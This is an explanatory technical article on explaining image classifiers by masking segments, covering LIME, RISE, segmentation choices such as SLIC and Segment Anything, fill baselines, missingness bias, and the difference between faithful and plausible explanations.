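# Explaining image classifiers by masking segments, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

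## How masking parts of an image explains a prediction

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "electric guitar" or "Labrador". A large network computes those scores from millions of learned numbers, and reading them does not explain why it classified a particular photograph as a guitar. Masking methods look for the reason by cutting the picture into pieces, hiding some of them, running the classifier again and recording how the guitar score changes. To a first approximation, the prediction depended on the pieces that lower the score a lot when hidden.

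Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), so its top answer was wrong. Their method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the picture. It identified the fretboard as one of the parts that supported "electric guitar", which helps explain the mistake, since a fretboard looks much the same on both instruments.

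Masking parts of an image tests which of them the classifier's score for a single class depends on. Scores for different classes can depend on different parts of the same image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a picture of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 network also found a cow. The paper's method, which averages scores over randomly masked copies of the image, traced "sheep" to the white sheep and "cow" to a black one.

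### Which score to explain

A classifier network computes its scores in two stages. The last layer gives each class c a raw number z_c, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An explanation can be based on a class's logit or its probability, and the two can give very different results. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If hiding a patch lowers all three logits by 1, the first class's logit halves but its probability stays the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this property to argue for probabilities in most cases. Two networks can return identical probabilities for every picture near a given one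 and still produce very different logit-based maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that alters a network without changing its probabilities, so that a logit-based map highlights the upper left corner whatever the picture shows there. Both papers are mainly about gradients, but the same problem affects masking, because a shift in all the logits that varies with the picture also changes the difference between a masked and an unmasked logit.

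Probabilities have a weakness of their own, which is saturation. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.9999. Hide a patch that brings the 10 down to 7 and the probability is still 0.998, so a probability map would show almost nothing where the logit fell by three. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both problems. They keep growing as p approaches 1, and since they depend only on p, adding the same amount to every logit leaves them alone. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses them to rank image patches that all have probabilities close to 1. (Statisticians call this quantity the logit too, which causes some confusion.)

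Explaining the score before or after the softmax also changes what the map shows. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a photograph whose top three classes were all kinds of elephant. Before the softmax, the maps for the three classes looked alike, because the same features count towards any elephant. After the softmax, each class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores, and the maps highlighted the ears as the feature that distinguished the three. The map from before the softmax is probably more useful for understanding why the network answered "elephant" at all, and the one from after it for understanding why the network chose that kind of elephant.

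Tests of which score gives better maps have had conflicting results, and they were run on gradient methods. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods which add up gradients along a path do better on logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the reverse for its own path method, with logits worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Masking methods for images mostly use the probability of one class as the score.

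### The five steps

Let x be the image, divided into d segments, which are groups of pixels that the method shows or hides together. A mask is a list of d ones and zeros, with 1 for each visible segment and 0 for each hidden one. Let S be the set of visible segments, and let f(x_S) be the classifier's score for the chosen class when only those segments show their original pixels. When every segment is visible, f(x_S) equals f(x), the score for the original image.

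Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, break the whole family of methods into the same five steps.

1. Segment the picture. They used a grid of 7 by 7 squares and, as an alternative, an algorithm called SLIC that groups pixels by colour and position, set to start from 49 centres.
2. Choose the masks. The simplest plans hide one segment at a time, or hide all but one. Others flip a coin for each segment.
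3. Replace the hidden segments. A network expects a full picture, so something has to fill the gap. This filling is the baseline. Pihlgren and Främling used the mean colour of the training images, fading in towards the middle of each segment.
4. Query the classifier with each masked picture and record f(x_S).
5. Compute a score for each segment from the list of masks and outputs.

The last step gives each segment an attribution, a number for how much that segment contributed to the output for the class. The simplest rule subtracts the score without the segment from the score with it. Suppose the guitar photograph scores 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.12 with the fretboard hidden (all the figures after 0.32 are invented). The fretboard then gets 0.20. A background patch whose removal leaves the score at 0.31 gets 0.01. If hiding the dog's face raises the score to 0.40, the face gets −0.08,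 because it was evidence for a competing class. Colouring each segment by its attribution gives an attribution map, the heat map that most papers print.

Negative values do occur in practice. Zintgraf and colleagues explained a network's prediction of "cockatoo" for a photograph of a cockatoo, and found that the bird's face supported the prediction while parts of its body counted against it. The network's second choice was "white wolf", and they suspect that the white body supported that class.

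Subtraction uses very few of the available measurements. With 49 segments there are 2^49 possible sets of visible segments, about 563 trillion. A method can measure only a sample of these and has to condense the results into 49 numbers, one per segment. Most of the named methods differ in how they do this. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods, some of them for tables and whole datasets, can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the results. The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can be combined with any way of summarising. For images, someone must first decide what counts as a feature.

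### Why segments, and why only inputs and outputs

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Hiding one rarely changes the predicted class, because an object is recognizable from the relationships among many pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing a single pixel to have no effect and were surprised to measure one, but they could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. They found that larger windows gave readable maps, until the windows became so large that the maps blurred, and settled on squares of 10 by 10 pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues add that masking pixels independently can cause erratic swings in the score, much as deliberately crafted noise does, and that it creates too many possible masks to sample well.

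Most of these methods give every pixel in a segment the same attribution, so the map cannot be finer than the segments. Some dependencies cannot be described in terms of segments at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because the tone belongs to the whole picture, a list of present and absent segments cannot express it.

The five steps use only the images sent to the classifier and the scores it returns, not its internals, so such methods are called model-agnostic, or black-box. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list convolutional networks, transformers and random forests among the models that people have explained with LIME. The same code would also work on a classifier available only as an online service. LIME can even work when the classifier returns just a yes or no for the class instead of a probability.

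The method needs less access to the network's internals, but it has to run the network many times. *SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, gives the usual number of passes per image as 1,000 for LIME and 4,000 or 8,000 for RISE, depending on the network. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that it took about ten minutes to explain each Inception prediction, and a year later Zintgraf and colleagues needed between 20 and 70 minutes per image using graphics processors. Hardware has improved since then, but that doesn't reduce the number of passes the method needs.

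### Methods that use gradients instead

A large rival family of methods uses gradients computed inside the network. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known of these methods, works on the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids (only 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50) that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by the grid's average gradient for the class, adds the grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Integrated Gradients instead fades the whole image in from a baseline such as black and adds up the gradients along the way.

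Covert and colleagues note that a gradient can be seen as the effect of an infinitesimally small perturbation. Masking makes a large perturbation, and the two methods can give opposite answers. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) constructed a function of two pixels that equals 1.0 when both have the value 127 and drops below 0.5 at the other points of a grid. The slope is zero at the peak, so the plain gradient gives neither pixel any credit. Blackening either pixel lowers the score by roughly half or more, which a masking method would detect with its first query. Integrated Gradients did better, but on some versions of the function it still gave one pixel zero credit, although both mattered equally near the peak. Because the function is artificial, it proves that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Kapishnikov and colleagues also note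 that a masking result is reliable only for the particular set of features removed and the particular way of removing them.

XRAI and SWAG are borderline cases because they score segments without masking any. XRAI, proposed by Kapishnikov and colleagues, segments the image six times at different scales and widens each segment by five pixels to include the object's edges. It computes Integrated Gradients for every pixel, once from a black baseline and once from a white one, because a black baseline alone gives black pixels no attribution. It then builds a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest total attribution per unit of area, and ranks the segments by the order in which it added them. SWAG is simpler. It averages a variant of the gradient within each of about 300 superpixels (segments of similar, neighbouring pixels), which requires only one forward and one backward pass.

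SWAG's maps look like those of a masking method, but a SWAG score is an average of slopes. It does not measure what the classifier returns when a segment is missing, because SWAG never runs the classifier with the segment removed. Kapishnikov and colleagues place their own method, XRAI, with the gradient methods.

Learned masks are the opposite border case. They hide parts of the picture, and Covert and colleagues count several of them as removal methods. But the method adjusts a mask pixel by pixel instead of trying out masks over fixed segments. It uses gradients sent back through the network to make the mask change the output as much as possible. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore class it with Grad-CAM, among the methods that need the network's internals.

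### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. It is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not the classifier works that way.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal. When this classifier labels a husky on snow as a wolf, a map that highlights the snow is faithful, even though it looks odd. A map that highlights the muzzle and ears would satisfy most people but misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

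They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students judged the same pictures both times, so a second look may explain part of the shift, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

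Everyone could check the map in this case because the flaw was put there deliberately. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Petsiuk and colleagues argue against judging a map by whether it highlights the object, and give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car partly by the road, a map that includes the road is correct, but it will score lower when compared with the box a person drew around the car.

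## Dividing the image into segments

Segmentation algorithms usually divide an image using only its pixels, without running the classifier. But when Pihlgren and Främling varied each step of the pipeline, they concluded that segmentation affects the quality of an explanation more than the choice of masking method does.

### Grids and superpixels

A grid is the simplest segmentation, and its only setting is the number of cells. Seven rows and seven columns divide a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The grid doesn't depend on what the image shows, so its lines cut through objects, and one square may contain half a dog's ear and some of the wall behind it.

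Superpixel algorithms place the boundaries where the colour changes. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, introduced SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, which starts from a grid and lets the cells change shape. For a picture of N pixels and k segments, it places k centres at a spacing of g = √(N/k). With 50,176 pixels and 49 centres, the spacing is 32 pixels. It then moves each centre to the spot with the least colour change among the nine pixels around it, which keeps segments from starting on an edge. Next, each pixel joins the nearest centre, where "nearest" takes in both colour and position:

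D = √(d_c² + (d_s / g)² m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, measured in CIELAB, a scale that roughly matches perceived differences, and d_s is the distance in pixels. The compactness setting m controls how much position counts. The algorithm then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and assigns the pixels again. Ten rounds are enough for most images. Finally, it reattaches stray pixels cut off from the rest of their segment.

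Suppose a pixel lies between two centres, 8 pixels from A and 24 from B, and its colour differs from A's by 20 and from B's by only 5. With the compactness m at its default of 10, its distance is 20.2 to A and 9.0 to B, so it joins B, whose colour is closer to its own. With m = 40, the distances are 22.4 and 30.4, so it joins A, which is nearer in the image. Low compactness therefore gives ragged segments that follow the edges of objects, while high compactness gives nearly square ones.

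*Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008) proposed quickshift, which has no starting grid. It first estimates a density for every pixel, which is high when many other pixels are close in both position and colour. A pixel in the middle of an even blue sky therefore has a higher density than one on the edge of a roof. According to VLFeat's *vl_quickshift* documentation, the algorithm then links each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density. The links form trees that lead to the densest pixels, and cutting every link longer than a set distance leaves one tree per segment. Using a wider neighbourhood for the density estimate or allowing longer links gives fewer, larger segments, but neither setting fixes their number in advance.

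The graph-based method of Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher starts with every pixel as its own region and merges regions. It links neighbouring pixels, gives each link a weight equal to the difference between the two, and works through the links from the smallest weight to the largest. *Segmentation Report*, a write-up hosted by the University of North Carolina, defines the two quantities that the merge test compares. The internal difference Int(A) is the largest weight in the cheapest set of links that holds region A together. The difference Dif(A, B) is the smallest weight on any link between A and B. The regions merge if

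Dif(A, B) ≤ min(Int(A) + k/|A|, Int(B) + k/|B|)

where |A| is the number of pixels in A, and k is now a threshold and no longer a number of segments. Felzenszwalb, in *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, shows examples with k at 500 and 1,000. At 500, a region of 50 pixels gets an extra allowance of 10 and a region of 5,000 pixels gets only 0.1, so small regions merge easily and large ones need a close match. Grass or fur has a large internal difference, which lets the method merge across a texture that would break up under a fixed colour threshold. A larger k gives larger segments, but the sizes vary widely within one image.

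The number of segments depends on the algorithm as well as the settings. *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, a page from scikit-image, the software library that many LIME programs use, compares four algorithms on one photograph of an astronaut. SLIC returned 196 segments although 250 were requested, the graph-based method returned 194, quickshift returned 695 and watershed returned 256. Watershed treats the edges in a picture as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from a set of starting points until the pools meet.

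Achanta and colleagues ranked such algorithms partly by the share of human-drawn boundaries that lay within two pixels of a segment boundary. At about 500 segments, this share was 84 percent for the graph-based method, 82 percent for SLIC and 79 percent for quickshift. Close agreement with human outlines does not imply that the segments suit any particular classifier.

### What the size of a segment allows

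If one segment covers a whole dog, hiding it shows whether the prediction depended on the dog or on its surroundings, but not whether the muzzle, the fur or the collar was responsible. Opposite effects within a segment can also cancel. If the dog's head raises the score by 0.3 and its body lowers it by 0.3, and the two effects add, the whole dog gets an attribution of zero. In the extreme case, one segment covers the entire image. Only two masks then exist, and the single attribution, the original score minus the baseline score, gives no information about location.

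At the other extreme, each segment is a single pixel. The resulting maps are hard to read and require far too many runs of the classifier. A linear model with a coefficient for each of 50,176 pixels needs at least that many masked copies to determine its coefficients, and LIME usually uses 1,000. Having too few copies is also a problem with ordinary superpixels. If quickshift produces 695 segments, 1,000 copies provide fewer than one and a half per coefficient, compared with 50 per coefficient for 20 segments.

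When a cue repeats across an image, an attribution map made from segments of intermediate size can be almost blank even though the cue decides the prediction. For example, a zebra's striped coat might be divided into 20 segments, and a classifier might return 0.9 for "zebra" when at least five of them are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding any one segment leaves the score at 0.9, so every segment gets an attribution of zero. Hiding segments at random barely helps. If each segment has an even chance of being visible, a given segment changes the output only when exactly four of the other 19 are visible, which happens about 0.7 percent of the time, so its average effect is about 0.006. A single segment around the whole coat would get an attribution of 0.8.

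Segments of very unequal size also distort how LIME weights the masked copies. LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, but by default it measures closeness by which segments are hidden, regardless of their area. Hiding a tiny segment therefore counts as much as hiding one that covers half the image. VisuaLIME's guide *Image Segmentation* warns of this for the graph-based method and recommends comparing the images themselves instead.

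### Segment Anything and a hierarchy of parts

If whole objects are too coarse and superpixels too fine, a method can start with whole objects and divide them only where that seems worthwhile. This requires an algorithm that can outline both objects and their parts. Segment Anything (SAM), a model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on a very large collection of images to draw such outlines. A user can point at an object to have SAM outline it, or SAM can place a regular grid of points over the image and outline each thing it finds. The resulting segments can overlap, so a car, its doors and its windshield may each have their own.

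Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, built a version of LIME on these outlines and called it DSEG-LIME. Masking needs segments that cover the picture without overlapping, so the method has to tidy up SAM's output first:

1. Run SAM with 32 points along each side of the picture.
2. Discard every segment smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of segments, compute the share of one that lies inside the other. If the share passes a threshold, the inner segment becomes a child of the outer one, so a door becomes a child of the car.
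4. Take the top level of the resulting tree, and give any uncovered area to the nearest segment.
5. Run LIME on these segments. To see more detail, split the highest-scoring ones into their children and run LIME again.

The second round can show which parts of an object matter. Given a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra, the image classifier EfficientNetB4 gave "zebra" as its top class with a probability of only 0.17. The first-level explanation highlighted the whole animal, and the second-level explanation highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes. The explanation for a banana was the same at both levels because SAM had found no parts in it. The procedure also splits only segments that score well in the first round, so it would miss parts that matter if their effects cancel out across the whole object.

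Knab and colleagues tested the segments on 100 images, three of them from an image generator. They tuned SLIC, quickshift, the graph-based method and watershed to give about as many segments as SAM, roughly 21 per image, and ran LIME with 256 masked copies per run. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments with unusually high attributions. In one check, they hid those segments and counted how often EfficientNetB4 changed its prediction. In another, they showed only those segments and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The last column below comes from a separate user study.

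| Segments | Changed when hidden (of 100) | Kept when shown alone (of 100) | Size of explanation | Mean user rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG) | 72 | 77 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Graph-based | 43 | 71 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

SAM's segments had a large advantage over the others when the test hid the explanation, but almost none when it showed the explanation alone. The advantage in the hiding test was smaller on the other three classifiers. On ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, hiding the explanation changed the prediction in 56 cases with SAM's segments and in 31 to 40 with the others. The figures were 82 compared with 62 to 74 on a vision transformer, and 67 compared with 53 to 64 on ConvNext, a more recent convolutional network.

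SAM's explanations were slightly larger and so hid more of the picture, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to be the main reason. When Knab and colleagues repeated the test at the second level of the tree, the explanations were nearly as large (0.16), yet hiding them changed the prediction in only 45 cases, against 39 for SLIC. On the test that showed the explanation alone, their score fell to 63, below SLIC's 74. The first-level segments probably did well because hiding them removed a whole object, leaving no part of it for the classifier to recognise.

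Another test measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell as segments were hidden in order from highest attribution to lowest, with lower scores being better. SAM's segments scored 1.12 with standard LIME, worse than SLIC's 0.81, but with three modified versions of LIME they scored between 0.44 and 0.50, clearly better than SLIC's. The ranking of the segmentations therefore depends on the version of LIME used, at least on this measure.

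In the user study, 59 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 28 people near the research group rated how well each of the five explanations for 20 pictures explained the predicted class. DSEG received the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 comparisons, or 60 percent. This is strong evidence that people prefer the outlines, but the participants could not check what the classifier had used, so the study measures plausibility.

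SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. Given a photograph of a hermit crab that was hard to make out against sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, while SLIC still produced segments that LIME could score. Methods other than LIME can also score SAM's segments. Explain Any Concept, for example, uses Shapley values.

### Ordinary superpixels on documents

Superpixels suit photographs because objects often differ in colour from their surroundings. A scanned invoice, by contrast, is mostly black marks on white paper, and much of its meaning comes from its layout. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how these differences affect LIME in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that it often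 confused.

They compared quickshift and SLIC with segmentations made for pages. One used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and another was a four-by-four grid. The rest combined the text boxes with grids of various sizes that covered only the paper between the boxes. In every case, LIME replaced hidden segments with black.

The comparison used four measures. Rank agreement is the correlation between the segment rankings from repeated runs of LIME, where 1 means the ranking never changed. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model reproduced. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's output as segments are restored, starting with the highest-ranked, and higher is better. The deletion score is the corresponding area as segments are removed in the same order, and lower is better.

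| Segments | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

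The text boxes did best on both insertion and deletion, and both superpixel methods did worse than the boxes on every measure. But the most stable segmentation was the plain grid, which is not based on the text. It has only 16 segments, so there are fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of masked copies. As Telnoff and colleagues added finer grids to the text boxes, agreement between runs fell, eventually below SLIC's. The differences in stability therefore largely reflect the number of segments, and are weak evidence of whether the segments match the layout.

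The row with one background segment uses the same text boxes as the best segmentation, plus a single segment for all the remaining paper. Its insertion score is 0.179, compared with 0.764 for the boxes alone. When only the boxes are segments, LIME apparently never blackens the paper around them, so the classifier always receives an image that looks like a page. Much of the text boxes' advantage may come from this rather than from a better division of the text.

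Telnoff and colleagues also tested whether LIME could expose a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier research had found that classifiers rely on it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. In those 15 documents, LIME with SLIC segments ranked it in the top five only five times. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so someone reading the map would miss it.

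The paper attributes the difference to SLIC merging the code with the background around it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding a segment that contains the code also hides the code, so the score should fall just as far. It seems likely that SLIC also split some codes among several segments, so that hiding one left the rest readable, and that noise in LIME's estimates, which had an R² of only 0.218, contributed. The comparison started from the documents where the text boxes had succeeded, so it could not reveal codes that only SLIC found. Still, the shortcut is real, and someone who used only SLIC would have missed it in most of these cases.

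### Segments drawn by hand

Text boxes work because someone knew in advance what mattered in a document. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user supply such knowledge. The user draws an outline around part of the picture or loads one from a file, such as a radiologist's markings of lung lesions. The program then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no segment can cross the outline. The user can also set the number of segments on each side, to get a detailed map of a lesion without cutting the healthy skin into hundreds of pieces. In one of the paper's skin photographs, ordinary LIME split the lesion into only two parts but cut the rest of the picture much more finely.

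A fixed outline also keeps the segments from shifting when the picture is noisy. When Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing noise to ten images of handwritten digits, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's under strong noise. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because the outline around the digit stayed the same at every noise level.

In a study, 20 participants rated LIMEcraft higher than LIME on every question and particularly valued being able to choose their own segments, but they were divided on whether they would want to use it. The main weakness, which Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge, is that people do not outline what they do not expect to matter. A doctor who has overlooked a lesion will not draw a line around it, and most users would not think to outline an identification code in the corner of an invoice unless they already suspected the classifier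 of using it as a shortcut.

### The case for segments that people recognize

Knab et al. and Telnoff et al. recommend segments that correspond to meaningful parts of the image. Their argument depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

An explanation is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the highlighted segment is, and people describe pictures in terms of objects and their parts. DSEG received 60 percent of the top ratings, which supports this about as well as a survey can.

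The next premise, about measurement, is that hiding a complete object removes everything the classifier could have used from it, while hiding one superpixel leaves the rest of the object in view. The zebra with 20 segments shows why this matters, and the 72 changed predictions, against 39 for SLIC, are consistent with the premise. But this reasoning supports any segment that contains a whole cue, whether or not people have a name for the cue. It also supports large segments over small ones, and hiding a door or a windshield is as likely as hiding a superpixel to leave the deciding evidence visible elsewhere.

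For the explanation to be more faithful as well, the classifier's output must depend on the same parts that people recognize. This isn't guaranteed, because a network trained on labelled photographs never receives SAM's outlines and can learn any pattern that helps to predict the label. Some of these patterns, like the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf pictures, are easy to outline once someone suspects them, but others cross the outlines. If a skin classifier relies on how sharply a lesion ends, for example, hiding either the lesion or the skin around it destroys the edge. Both segments then appear important, and the map would suggest that the classifier used the lesion and the skin when it used only the border between them. Knab and colleagues accept the general point that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works.

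*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a method called CAVLI that measures this mismatch for one concept at a time. For a picture classified as "cow", CAVLI finds the superpixels most strongly associated with a concept such as grassland, defined by a set of example images. It separately finds the superpixels most involved in the classification and computes how much the two groups overlap. A large overlap would suggest that the network was recognising cows by the grassland around them.

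The objection is correct about faithfulness, but it does not favour ordinary superpixels, which follow changes in colour that may have just as little to do with the classifier. A mismatch also does not make the measurement false. If hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.5, that remains true whatever the classifier was using. But a reader who sees a neatly outlined dog may assume the face was responsible when it was the collar. Repeating the explanation with a second segmentation, such as a plain grid, is an easy precaution, because a cue that is split between segments in one will often fall inside a single segment in the other.

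## Replacing a masked segment

The content that fills a hidden segment, called the baseline, can change the classifier's output more than the loss of the segment does. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered the probability to 0.391. When LIME greyed out much of the background but left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003.

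### The usual baselines

Let M be the mask enlarged to the size of the image, and let b be a filler image of the same size. The classifier then receives

x_S = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The baselines differ only in b.

| Baseline | What fills the hidden segment | What the fill is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, or the mean colour of the training images | Nothing in this image |
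| Segment mean | The average colour of the segment | The hidden pixels |
| Blur | The same area of a blurred copy of the image | The hidden pixels and those around them |
| Noise | A random colour for every pixel | Nothing in this image |
| Patch from another image | The same area of a random training image | Nothing in this image |
| Classical inpainting | Colours extended inwards from the segment's edge | The visible pixels |
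| Generative inpainting | New content from a trained image generator | The visible pixels |

By default, LIME fills a masked segment with the segment's mean colour. Covert and colleagues report that RISE uses zeros and that two methods that learn a mask use blur. Many programs subtract the mean colour of the training images before passing a picture to the network, so zeros give black if they are written before that step and grey if they are written after it.

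Blur and the segment mean are computed from the pixels they are supposed to hide, so some of the content remains. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 pictures from ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train many of these classifiers. With the whole picture blurred, the network still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32.

Agarwal and Nguyen also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the gap in four ways. An Inception network recognized 92.3 percent of the untouched photographs. It still recognized 26.4 percent when the gap was filled with blur, 13.3 percent with grey, 8.9 percent with generative inpainting and 4.4 percent with noise. They conclude that inpainting removes the bird more thoroughly than blur or grey does. But noise gave the lowest figure even though it leaves the bird's outline visible. A low figure can therefore occur because the fill itself causes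 errors, as well as because it removes the evidence.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Some fills are random, and the score for a visible set S should then be an average over many of them:

f(x_S) = average of f(x_S, X), with the fill X drawn from a distribution q

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes two choices of q. Marginal replacement ignores the visible pixels and draws from p(X), the distribution of the hidden area across all images. Conditional replacement draws from p(X | x_S), the distribution of that area in images with these visible pixels. Patches from random training images are marginal replacements, and a constant colour counts as a marginal replacement with only one possible value. Inpainting approximates conditional replacement. Blur and the segment mean fit neither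 definition because they depend on the hidden pixels.

Marginal and conditional fills can give very different attributions for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "zebra" if the head is striped and 0 otherwise, ignoring the body. One training image in ten shows a zebra, with stripes on both head and body, and the other nine have no stripes. If the head is hidden in a photograph of a zebra, a marginal fill is striped one time in ten, so the average score drops from 1 to 0.1 and the head's attribution is 0.9. A conditional fill is always striped because the visible body is, so the score stays at 1 and the head's attribution is 0.

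If only the body is visible, the marginal average is 0.1, the same as with nothing visible. The conditional average is 1, so the body gets a credit of 0.9 even though the classifier never uses it.

Marginal replacement therefore shows how the classifier's output changes when this area changes and the rest stays as it is. Conditional replacement gives the output that someone should expect if they know only the visible pixels. If the classifier returned exactly correct probabilities, the conditional average would be the true probability of the class given those pixels. Marginal replacement seems better for finding out what a classifier relies on, but it produces unrealistic images, such as a striped body with part of a bus where the head should be.

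### The out-of-distribution objection

Images like that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set. The main objection to masking is that a classifier's output on such images may not reflect its normal behaviour. The argument has four premises.

1. An attribution should show what a segment's content contributed. The method therefore needs the classifier's output with that content gone and everything else unchanged.
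2. A fill does change something else. It adds edges, flat areas or mismatched textures that training images rarely contain.
3. The network may respond to these additions, because its training gave it no reason to ignore them.
4. The method records only the output, so it credits the whole change to the missing segment.

The attributions therefore partly measure how the classifier reacts to the fill. Grey squares clearly add something to the image, but it is less certain that good inpainting does. Only experiments can show whether a particular network responds to such additions.

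Even if all four premises hold, the ranking of the segments can be unaffected. If every grey segment lowered the score by an extra 0.05, each attribution would be 0.05 too high, but their order would stay the same. The fill is a bigger problem when it changes the output so much that the choice of hidden segments makes little difference. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the classifier often assigned LIME's greyed images a probability near zero, whichever segments were hidden. LIME then had few differences to learn from, and its map changed with every new set of random masks.

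They also counted how often the network predicted each class for 100,000 of LIME's greyed images. About 20.5 percent of the predictions fell into three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). When they inpainted the segments instead of greying them, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

### Experiments on missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blackened squares of 16 by 16 pixels in the ResNet's input and deleted the same squares from the transformer's input.

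When a random half of each image was removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter removed, its changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least prominent squares were removed first, which suggests that the black squares caused the changes, not the missing content. Most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same, and those that changed were usually for a class related to the original.

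They then ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring squares for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, these lists were barely more similar than random lists would be, and hiding the squares LIME ranked highest changed predictions no faster than hiding random ones. For the transformer, hiding squares in the order LIME ranked them for that network changed predictions fastest, ahead of rankings made for other networks.

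The bias also appeared with other fills, including the mean colour and random colours, and with SLIC superpixels. Blurring the segment reduced the bias but leaked some of the segment's content.

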